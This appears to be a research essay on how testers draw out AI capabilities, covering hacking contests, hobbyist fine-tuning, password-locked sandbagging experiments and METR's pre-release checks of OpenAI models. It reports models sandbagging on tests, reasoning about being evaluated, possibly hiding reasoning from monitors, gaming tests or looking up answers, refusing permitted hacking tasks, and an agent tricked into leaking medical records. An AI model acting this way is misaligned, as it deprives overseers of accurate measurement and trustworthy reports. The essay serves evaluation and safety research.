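Palisade Research's 95% score on InterCode-CTF came from one small team working for several weeks on old exercises. In March 2025, Palisade let anyone with an AI agent enter two live hacking contests with new exercises. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) argues from the results that open contests can uncover abilities a single team would miss. Hobbyists who fine-tune open-weight models are a much larger group of outsiders, and they have been doing similar work for years, mostly without prizes.

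### Two contests in March 2025

AI vs. Humans ran for 48 hours on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking, and had a prize pool of $7,500. Its 20 exercises covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade aimed for a difficulty at which its existing agent, React&Plan, would solve about half of them. Cyber Apocalypse started five days after AI vs. Humans ended and had 62 exercises on a wider range of subjects.

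| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans, solved of 20 | Cyber Apocalypse, solved of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | A start-up | 19 (20th place) | 20 (859th place) |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | A frontier developer | 19 (30th) | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 (33rd) | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 (65th) | Did not enter |
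| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

Petrov and Volkov put CAI in the top 5% of the 403 teams in AI vs. Humans and the top 10% of the roughly 8,000 in Cyber Apocalypse. These figures count every registered team, and more than half of the teams in each contest solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one exercise, CAI was in the top 13% in AI vs. Humans and the top 21% in Cyber Apocalypse.

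The places in AI vs. Humans mean less than they seem to. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 exercises, so 20th was the best place open to a team that had missed one. Speed decided the order among the rest. (Hack The Box also counts eight AI teams, one more than Petrov and Volkov list.)

### Seventeen hours or five hundred

Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI hacking tools, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, and most didn't reply. It also invited three research groups and two frontier developers, and one of each accepted. CAI's team and several individuals hadn't been invited but asked to join. Petrov and Volkov group the entrants by current affiliation, so an "individual" could in principle be a former employee of an AI developer.

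In AI vs. Humans, Imperturbable solved as many exercises as CAI, though its builder spent 17 hours on it and CAI's builders spent about 500 on their scaffold. Imperturbable combined Claude Code with EnIGMA, the public scaffold that had done well on InterCode-CTF, and used different prompts for the two subjects. Most of the prompt changes stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, or steered it towards tools it could use more easily. An experienced tester would recognise these as ordinary fixes.

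The frontier developer was probably Anthropic, because FCT's place and score match those in Anthropic's account of the contest. Its researcher was moving into a new apartment that day and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time, which is hard to reconcile with Petrov and Volkov's ranking of two AI teams 20th and 21st. The late start lowered Claude's place but not the number of exercises it solved. Anthropic solved as many as an individual entrant did, and had 17 hours to spare.

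Anthropic's staff also made elicitation mistakes in other contests that year. In one, they accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of its tool for running commands. In picoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher pasted exercises into the chat window by hand, and much faster once it had Kali Linux, which Palisade had also used on InterCode-CTF.

This is good evidence that people can elicit well without working for a developer, but it has two weaknesses. Imperturbable ran partly on Claude Code, so it benefited from whatever Anthropic's engineers had built into that product. The exercises were also too easy to separate good teams from excellent ones. Four agents scored 19, so nobody can tell whether CAI's extra 483 hours helped.

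### Did the crowd beat Palisade?

React&Plan, the agent from Palisade's InterCode-CTF work, solved 14 exercises in AI vs. Humans. If Palisade had tested only that agent, it would have reported 70% when other people could get 95%. But Palisade's other entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt about hacking exercises, also solved 19. Palisade could have found the higher score by trying a second scaffold, with no contest at all. (Some of the difference may also come from the model, since Palisade had developed React&Plan with OpenAI's models and Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's.)

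In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 exercises and Palisade's best agent solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two-thirds of the exercises required the agent to interact with another machine, which they hadn't designed their software to do. The software should have worked on the other exercises, about 20 in all, but Palisade's best agent solved at most a quarter of them. So an outsider clearly beat Palisade, but it was one start-up with a well-developed product rather than a crowd, and no other outside AI team took part.

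### Paying strangers to elicit

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties" as a cheap way to keep track of what AI can do. Hackers hold hundreds of contests a year, and a government or research agency could pay for an AI track at some of them. The agency would fund the prizes and some coordination, the organisers would supply the exercises, and the entrants would bring their own agents. Policymakers could then compare the best AI result with human results on the same exercises. Petrov and Volkov think a popular track might eventually need little or no funding. They also used the human solving times from Cyber Apocalypse to estimate that AI could solve exercises that took a typical participant about an hour.

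The low price depends on people working for much less than their time is worth. In late 2024 and early 2025, AISI ran a bounty in which it offered to buy or license scaffolds from the public, along with new tests of autonomous agents. It expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development for the tests. At that rate, CAI's scaffold alone would have cost £50,000 to £100,000.

AISI can run the scaffolds it buys on unreleased models, which gives its scheme an advantage over a contest that may leave its sponsor with only a score. AISI extended its first deadline because more people were interested than it had expected.

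An early proposal for bounties, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance. Palisade's contest supports that concern, since it attracted only a handful of outside AI teams, but later contests have been bigger. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 156 AI-agent teams registered for NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box, and that 120 of them attempted at least one exercise. But people oversaw these agents, so the scores measure a person and a model together.

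Good hackers seem to be the keenest users of agents. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 teams at a 2026 contest used agents. An agency that wanted to measure elicitation would have to keep people out of the loop, as Palisade did, or it would partly be measuring their hacking skill.

### How hobbyists learn

Many people who fine-tune open-weight models gather on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running AI models on one's own hardware. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and more than 730,000 comments from the forum, from March 2023 to January 2025, and read a sample closely. They found industry practitioners there as well as casual users and enthusiasts.

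Members learn largely by showing each other unfinished work. Someone posts a model, a dataset or a tool, and others try it, point out cherry-picked test results and suggest what to do next. One member released WizardVicunaLM, a model fine-tuned with a new training method, but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Several others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them on the forum. The laser builders also learned from people who had already built a working laser, but they did so through private visits and phone calls, whereas anyone can read a forum thread, including a tester who arrives two years later.

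Hobbyists also publish their training data. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Teknium, who developed the Hermes models, released the full fine-tuning dataset of over a million examples. Hermes models had often ranked high on public leaderboards.

Fine-tuning is still not easy. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning came from people who needed help with the process. The discussions focused on small models, which need less computing power. The organisers of a 2023 contest, described in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), gave entrants one graphics processor and 24 hours to fine-tune a model. The entrants mostly chose their training data carefully and adjusted the settings of popular public software. The organisers helped produce tutorials for novices,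 which suggests that people can write down at least the basics.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes about 34% of Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 to developers with no affiliation. But many developers who adapt other people's models compress or repackage them for ordinary computers, or build tools for making images. Little of the skill this takes is skill at drawing out what a model can do.

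Some hobbyists get striking results. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, dnhkng describes taking first place by duplicating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model, without retraining it. Duplicating one layer did nothing and duplicating too many made the model worse, so finding the right number took experimentation. Willison (2025) reports that the makers of Shisa V2 405B, a model fine-tuned for Japanese, found that it outperformed GPT-4 in that language and had to switch to GPT-4.1 to grade its answers.

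### One base model, three versions

A leaderboard can't show whether outsiders match a model's own developer, because the entries start from different models. GLM-4.5-Air allows a better comparison. Its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, released both the finished model and the base model, the version before post-training. Anyone with enough computing power can start from the same base model as Z.ai's post-training staff and train it however they like. METR could never do this with GPT-4.

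At least two outside teams have done so. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by the start-up Prime Intellect that beat Z.ai's on all six tests the team ran. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version, which beat Z.ai's on 19 of 20 tests. Amazon's team also tested INTELLECT-3 and found that it beat Z.ai's version on only 8 of the 20.

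Three of the tests appear in both reports:

| Test | Tested by | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Prime Intellect | 82.0 | 88.0 | – |
| | Amazon | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | Prime Intellect | 73.3 | 74.4 | – |
| | Amazon | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | Prime Intellect | 61.5 | 69.3 | – |
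| | Amazon | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |

INTELLECT-3 leads in programming whoever runs the tests, but its lead in mathematics and science disappears when Amazon runs them. Chance could explain differences this small, but so could elicitation, since Prime Intellect knew the right settings for its own model. For the same reason, Rufus-Air's 19 wins out of 20 are somewhat less convincing until someone other than Amazon reproduces them. A few of the leads are too large to explain this way. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, Rufus-Air scored 76.9 and Z.ai's version scored 33.6.

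Amazon also had the advantage of working later. Prime Intellect was already comparing its model with Z.ai's in December 2025, and Amazon published in September 2026, after further public progress.

Neither team is a group of hobbyists. Each used 512 high-end processors at its peak, and Amazon develops its own AI models. Like hobbyists, though, both teams relied heavily on public material. Chang and colleagues took all the examples for their first training stage from 17 public datasets, several of which contain answers written by models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. Through these examples, Amazon's team acquired some of what those companies' staff knew about post-training without anyone having to explain it.

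Chang and colleagues complain that in most published accounts of post-training "the details a team would actually need are the least disclosed". Their examples include handling the chat format consistently across training stages. This is another case of Collins's relational knowledge, and Amazon's team has now written it down.

These results are better evidence about post-training than about elicitation. The first stage alone used nine million examples, so the training probably taught the model new things as well as drawing out what it could already do. A tester who wants to know what a model can do would normally use far fewer examples.

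### Getting past a refusal

Institutes have run several public red-teaming contests, in which people try to make a model break its rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes one that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran online with NIST in late 2024. The 457 people enrolled tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as they could from three language models. Singapore's media regulator held another, on bias, across nine countries and languages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a contest on the online platform Gray Swan Arena, where entrants attacked AI agents for cash prizes. One entrant got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

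Successes like this show that members of the public can make models do things their developers tried to prevent, but not that the same people could measure what a model is able to do. Someone trying to get past a refusal can see right away whether it worked, but a tester measuring ability can't see how much better the next attempt might be. A red-teamer can also win with a forbidden answer full of mistakes, even though those mistakes are what matters when measuring ability.

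Red-teaming and capability elicitation use some of the same skills, since people who read a model's replies closely and adjust their approach do better at both. But a red-teamer's skill at getting past refusals is of little use to a tester whose copy of the model rarely refuses.

### Who wins

Open contests don't necessarily produce winners from outside the field. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) looked at five contests for finding bias in AI systems. Most were open to people who couldn't write code, yet the winners mainly had quantitative backgrounds, often related to AI. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how a team of NVIDIA staff won a mathematics contest for AI models on Kaggle, a site that hosts open data-science competitions. NVIDIA trains models itself, so the win isn't evidence of what people without experience at a developer can do.

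A contest's winners are also a poor guide to how well a typical outside team would do. Suppose only one outside team in twenty could match a developer's staff. In a contest with 100 teams drawn at random from this group, the chance that at least one could do so is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. An institute that hired one outside team at random would have a 5% chance of getting one that good. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Palisade's later contest for examples of AI agents misbehaving gave prizes to only nine of 295 submissions, for a total of $3,750.

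This objection is much weaker for AI vs. Humans, where four of the seven agents that Petrov and Volkov list solved 19 exercises. The entrants chose to take part, and people who expected to do badly presumably stayed away, but they weren't the best of a hundred. An institute can also hire the winners rather than hire at random, or it can buy their scaffolds, as AISI offered to do.

### Before release

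Hobbyists and contest entrants work almost entirely with released models. They can spend months on one, compare notes with thousands of other people, and, if its weights are open, inspect and retrain it. An outside tester of an unreleased model may have less than a week with it and be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

Hobbyists do get some relevant practice. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research finding that users of open models tend to move to each new one as it overtakes the last. They also describe how much effort goes into making new releases work with the community's software. Testers face a similar task when they start on an unfamiliar model, but they can't ask a community forum for help.

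Petrov and Volkov suggest that developers could use open contests to check their own evaluations. To do this before release, a developer would have to give strangers access to a model whose dangers it hadn't finished measuring. It would probably prefer to invite a few people who had already won other contests.

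## Experiments that hide a capability and ask testers to recover it

In a contest, testers can see whether they beat other people, but not how far they fell short of what the model could do. Researchers can measure this shortfall, called the elicitation gap, by hiding an ability on purpose. They train a model to do badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password, then try to restore the ability without the password. They can also use the password to see how well the unlocked model does, and compare how close each elicitation method comes to that level.

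### Locking a model

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained open-weight models with about seven billion parameters to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the other prompts contained a decoy, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so that the models would respond only to the real password.

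The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A convenient measure of success is the share of the gap that a method closes,

$$r=\frac{s-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}}-s_{\text{locked}}}$$

where $s$ is the score after elicitation and the other two are the model's scores without and with the password. A method that does nothing has $r=0$, and one that does as well as the password has $r=1$.

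### One good example

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more to learn from than a single letter and is harder to memorise. On the code-explaining task, training on reference answers never brought the model up to its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate those answers well.

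When the demonstrations were poor, adding more of them didn't raise performance past a certain level. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. Researchers outside the AI developers had therefore found a likely weakness in a developer's elicitation.

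Prompting was less reliable. Few-shot prompting (putting worked examples in the prompt) sometimes wasn't enough to recover the hidden capability on MMLU, where the researchers had trained the model to answer badly even after seeing a correct example.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to recover hidden capabilities, including few-shot prompting, training the model not to refuse, and fine-tuning on good answers. According to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning generally worked best. *The Elicitation Game* also introduced a method of hiding capabilities that is harder to overcome, called "circuit breaking", which trains the model so that chosen inputs disrupt its internal activity. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could still recover hidden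 capabilities, but that activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models.

### Five models and a blue team

In these studies the researchers knew which models they had locked. Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by not telling the testers which models were locked. They studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. A red team from AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models, and a blue team of AISI researchers had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

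The red team had trained two of the five models to hide some of their ability. One, "Cedar", was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate a Llama with 8 billion, which lowered its scores on most of the tests. The other, "Oak", was made from the same large model and did badly only on InterCode-CTF, the hacking benchmark that Palisade had nearly solved in 2024. Oak's password was the indentation of the list of available tools. It used its full ability only if the list was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

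The other three were honest, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning. The third, "Yew", was a copy of the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It read transcripts, tried many prompts, and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed", and it put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, even though Yew was a small Llama that the team also had, under its own name, as a trusted model for comparison. The probes did flag Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Prompting misled the team badly, because seemingly random prompts could raise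 an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's.

The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. For each test it trained on, the team took one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a task correctly and trained the model on it many times. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team correctly identified it as hiding a capability. The team also stopped accusing one of the honest models. But it now wrongly judged Oak to be honest, after catching it the first time, so its final score was two out of five.

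It missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up training on tasks that involve tools. It trained Oak on demonstrations from other tests instead, but this did not improve Oak's hacking. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one InterCode-CTF transcript, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, from 28% to 41%, so $r$ was about 2.7. The original Llama had scored 56%, which suggests that the red team's training had also done some damage that the password couldn't undo. The score with the password is therefore a minimum for what a locked model can do, and the accuracy of the elicitation gap measured in these experiments depends on how well the password works.

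### A sandbagger with a formatting problem

Oak underperformed mainly by making broken tool calls. It would write "function" where the software expected "name", and the command wouldn't run. The red team noted that software that tolerated such errors might have removed the gap entirely.

The blue team saw the failed calls but couldn't treat them as proof of sandbagging, because the honest Llama made similar mistakes. A tester following METR's guidelines wouldn't have needed proof, since a recurring formatting mistake is a spurious failure whatever its cause. The tester would have fixed it and rerun the task. Ordinary care with the scaffold might have recovered much of Oak's ability without fine-tuning, even if the tester never suspected sandbagging.

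Taylor and colleagues draw a similar lesson about fine-tuning, which was their best way of detecting sandbaggers. It also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 points in one case, and so caused false alarms. Those rises showed that the honest models had been under-elicited too, so they count as errors only when the aim is to detect sandbagging. The researchers therefore recommend that developers train models on the kind of task they are about to test, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

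### Fine-tuning for elicitation, step by step

A tester starts by splitting the tasks, and a beginner can follow the published recipe for this exactly. Greenblatt and colleagues kept 30% of their problems for elicitation and a separate 20% for scoring. (They had used the rest to build the locked models.)

Choosing the demonstrations requires more experience. They have to be correct, and the model has to be able to imitate them. An expert can write them, a stronger model can supply them, or the tester can collect the model's own successful runs. Each source has drawbacks. Experts are slow and expensive. Taylor and colleagues warn that another model's demonstrations may disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through problems. Someone testing the most capable model has no stronger model to use, and demonstrations from a weaker one may hold the score down, as those from Llama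 7B did.

The supervised training mostly follows a standard procedure. The tester trains the model on the same few examples many times, measures its score along the way and keeps the best version. The blue team chose the best version by its score on the evaluation itself, which slightly inflates the result.

The difficulties here are mostly in the engineering. In their commentary on the game in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom single out chat templates, the code that arranges instructions, messages and tool results into the text a model reads. They found these templates hard to debug, and the ones for Mistral's models put system messages in a place they hadn't expected. Someone who had worked with those models before would have known this, and outside testers can now learn it from the commentary.

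If nobody can produce good demonstrations but people or software can recognise a good answer, the tester can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues used a simple version called expert iteration. The model answered 640 problems, they trained it on the 64 best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and explaining code. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will give about six correct answers in 640, but one that succeeds once in 1,000 will probably give none, so all 64 answers chosen for training will be wrong.

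Reinforcement learning is also where inside experience seems to matter most. Greenblatt and colleagues tried PPO, a standard but more complicated algorithm, and had trouble getting it to work. They say that for behaviours more complex than the ones they studied, "the RL expertise of labs may be required". Few other papers by outside researchers name a specific elicitation skill that developers' staff may have and others may lack.

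The tester also has to avoid teaching the model a new ability and mistaking it for one it already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a latent ability and a missing one can look identical before training. The amount of training needed can help distinguish them. *Bits That Count* finds that when an ability is latent, a few bits of information in one example can unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, can close up to half of a performance gap.

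But even a single example can sometimes teach a model all it needs to pass a test. In the auditing game, most models scored close to 100% at noughts and crosses after training on one demonstration. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could replay the moves it had seen. A tester has to know the test well to notice this. Testers can also give the same training to a model already known to be weak, as the blue team did, and see how much it improves. Whether teaching matters depends on the threat. If attackers could fine-tune the model themselves, the tester should also count what they could teach it.

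Finally, the tester scores the model on the held-out set. The recipe covers the scoring, but if the score has hardly changed, the tester must judge whether the model lacks the ability or the examples were poor.

### When a low score after fine-tuning means something

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives three conditions that must hold before a fine-tuned model's score can be treated as an upper limit on its ability. Any underperformance on the test tasks must also appear on the training tasks, the training must penalise it, and the training must succeed in removing what it penalises.

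Underperformance may not show up in training if there are few tasks. Suppose, as in Redwood's example, that a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that the training set doesn't include it. This happened with Oak, whose hacking score didn't change after it was trained on other tests.

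Training on human demonstrations may not penalise underperformance if the model could do the task better than the demonstrators, or differently. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy the experts might learn to check less and do worse. Redwood Research worries more about "boring failures" like this than about models scheming to interfere with their own training.

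Even training that penalises underperformance may not remove it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers a model produces. When Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid producing good answers, reinforcement learning failed to restore the ability in several of them, though supervised training on good examples did restore it. Supervised training could also fail if a model can tell its own text from text written by someone else, because it could then imitate demonstrations faithfully during training and still underperform when it generates its own text. Redwood mentions a proposal to address this by building demonstrations in which human text is inserted irregularly into the model's own.

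All of this concerns what a model might do by itself once people are using it. Redwood considers it simpler to judge what people could make a model do, because that depends on how the testers' labour and skills compare with the attackers'. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist, but they don't outmatch all the world's machine-learning researchers combined. Redwood therefore advises developers to repeat their tests as public methods improve.

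### How far the recipe gets an outsider

Greenblatt and colleagues worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the University of Cambridge when they published their method. The blue team at AISI then used it successfully on Cedar during the game and on Oak afterwards. This is a clear case of one group learning elicitation know-how from another group's paper, which none of Collins's laser builders managed to do. The blue team may also have had some personal help. Taylor and colleagues thank Fabien Roger, one of the method's inventors, for comments and discussions, and one of their advisers worked at Anthropic. But the method is simple enough that a reader could probably apply it from the paper alone.

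The blue team mainly lacked time and software. Taylor and Bloom say the team had too little time before the game to build its tools or find out which methods were most promising. A developer's staff would presumably already have had code for training agents.

Testers can do the supervised part of the recipe without the weights if they have a way to submit training examples, as METR did for GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface. Reinforcement learning needs more access and, in 2024 at least, seemed to need more expertise. Start-ups have since post-trained open-weight models much larger than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues used, so that expertise has probably spread.

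None of these experiments compared people who had worked at a developer with people who hadn't. An institute could do this by giving the same locked model to a developer's post-training staff and to a few outside teams, with equal time and computing power, and measuring how much of the gap each team closed.

### Natural failures and artificial ones

Abilities that researchers hide deliberately may be easier to recover than those hidden by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the task well when given the password, so the good behaviour was always easy to reach. Very small models that had been locked from the beginning of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* reports difficulty training models to sandbag in a way that survives even weak countermeasures, which also suggests that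 artificial locks are easy to break. Researchers also cannot run this kind of experiment on an ability that nobody knows how to bring out, because there would be no password.

Taylor and Bloom argue that a password lock has the same structure as ordinary under-elicitation. In both cases, the model does better under some condition that the tester hasn't found.

That seems right for many post-training artefacts. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex with a report to an absent user, and a few transcripts of properly finished work would probably have trained away this simple habit. It is less convincing for an agent that manages a twelve-hour task badly, because there may be no single habit to remove and the tester may have no good twelve-hour transcript to train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

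## What METR asked OpenAI about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Researchers who lock a model can use the password to check for hidden capabilities. METR had no such check when it tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, that November. So it read transcripts and sent OpenAI a list of questions about how the models had been trained and what OpenAI's own staff had seen. Recognising post-training artefacts, the fourth elicitation skill, takes both judgement and facts only the developer has, and the questions help separate the two.

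### What METR measured and read for itself

METR spent three weeks testing GPT-5 and could see its reasoning traces in some of the tests. The model's time horizon was a little over two hours, up from an hour and a half for o3, according to the system card OpenAI published with it. METR classified the model's failures itself, and it was confident that the failures were real on at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved.

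A monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read the traces noticed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly named the METR task it was working on, but in others it guessed the wrong test or organization.

METR had two weeks to evaluate Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost six hours. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and human reviewers judged that 14 were cheating. Counting those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The drop was this large presumably because some of the 14 runs were on long tasks, which few models solve.

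METR's staff also read many failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Excluding those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for problems only in failed runs.

The search for sandbagging in Codex-Max was much smaller than the one for GPT-5. METR had 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. People read 30 of them, and the monitor scanned the other 51. It flagged seven, all false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If 5% of runs contained sandbagging reasoning and the monitor did equally well on them, it would still have about a 13% chance of catching none in 51 runs.

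### What OpenAI had to tell METR

METR sent OpenAI its questions about Codex-Max on 5 November and received the most critical answers five days later. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, did not verify the answers, and assumed for its assessment that they were true. It published only summaries. Sato, who works at METR, said the GPT-5 report left out the exact wording of the checklist and some details, but that no redaction affected the conclusions.

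| What OpenAI told METR | About | What an outsider could find out without asking |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | Both models | Fine-tuning might recover a suppressed ability |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Both | Very little, since successful hiding would leave clean traces |
| METR's measurements fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute | Both | Whether scores fit the trend over time, but not how much compute OpenAI used |
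| It had no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed | Both | A fair amount, by reading traces and testing monitors on known cases |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Both | Only what other people publish, mostly after release |
| It knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance | GPT-5 | Whether techniques the outsider already knows would help |
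| It had shared any such technique or tool that it knew of | Codex-Max | The same |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Codex-Max | Nothing |
| It did not let the model handle security-critical functions without some human oversight | Codex-Max | Nothing |
| It gave METR confidential information about the assumptions in METR's six-month forecast | Codex-Max | Nothing |

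The assertion about training pressure is the hardest to replace. If OpenAI had penalised misaligned reasoning (reasoning at odds with what the developer wants) whenever it appeared, the model might have learned to leave it out of the traces. Testers could not then find it by reading the traces, however skilled they were. The assertion also covers only "direct" pressure, so the model could still have learned to hide its reasoning as a side effect of other training.

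The assertion about compute is a rough check on sandbagging. Developers can predict roughly how capable a model should be from the compute that went into it, and a model that was holding back would score below the prediction. But the check can't detect a weakness that all the earlier models shared, because the trend would look just as smooth if METR had under-elicited every one of them by the same factor.

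OpenAI's assertion about elicitation changed between the two models. For GPT-5, OpenAI said that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance. For Codex-Max, it said that it had shared any such technique with METR, which leaves open whether there were any. Both assertions depend on what counts as "drastically" and cover only techniques that OpenAI's staff knew of. The declaration in METR's guidelines has the second weakness too.

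The last item in the table includes how long OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model in-house before release, which no transcript contains. METR had to guess this for its forecast and chose 60 days. Confidential information from OpenAI later allowed a more confident estimate.

Only the assertion about whether the traces can be monitored requires much experience reading transcripts, and METR could judge that itself. The rest are mostly facts about one model's training or OpenAI's internal practices. Someone who had left OpenAI a year earlier wouldn't know them either. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the GPT-5 answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

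Neither published list covers whether the model had been trained on tasks like METR's. METR could only say that it expected one public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to be quite similar to tasks in the model's training.

### 6,390 transcripts of attempted hacking

Two government institutes have shown how much testers can learn about artefacts from transcripts alone. The UK AI Security Institute had nine models from two developers attempt 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. It gave the models code names such as A1 and B4.

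Staff began by reading failed attempts at ten of the tasks. They then counted message lengths and tool calls across the whole set, searched for keywords, and had GPT-4.1 label individual messages in a small subset. Labelling ten failed transcripts from each model cost about £300. Staff spot-checked the labels but didn't validate them statistically.

The worst problem was that model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It wrote some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" hundreds of times in a row, usually submitting it as the flag. It used the flag submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

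Three other models, A1, B2 and B3, gave up more politely, writing long messages of resignation before they stopped using their tools. One of A1's messages began "My dearest friend". AISI also found that A3 and A4 had barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set reasoning to "high".

B4's refusals are a clear example of an artefact that makes a score too low. If B4 could succeed in half of the attempts it made in earnest but refused 30% of the time, its measured success rate would be 35%. Giving it ten attempts at each task would solve the problem if the refusals were random, since the chance of ten refusals in a row would be about 1 in 170,000. But B4 ran almost no commands on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that AISI plotted, which suggests that it refused some tasks nearly every time, and more attempts wouldn't help with those. AISI thought B4 might have achieved a much higher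 pass rate, but couldn't tell from its data how much higher.

### Looking for cheats

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test logs for tasks that agents had passed without solving them as intended. GPT-5 had found the answer online in three of Cybench's 40 exercises, and o3 in one. Of 498 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem, and o3 had passed two by looking up a newer version of the software.

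In CVE-Bench, an agent's task is to attack a server through a particular known flaw. On CAISI's 15 tasks from this benchmark, at least five models found another way to produce the required effect. GPT-4o, for example, sent one server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding.

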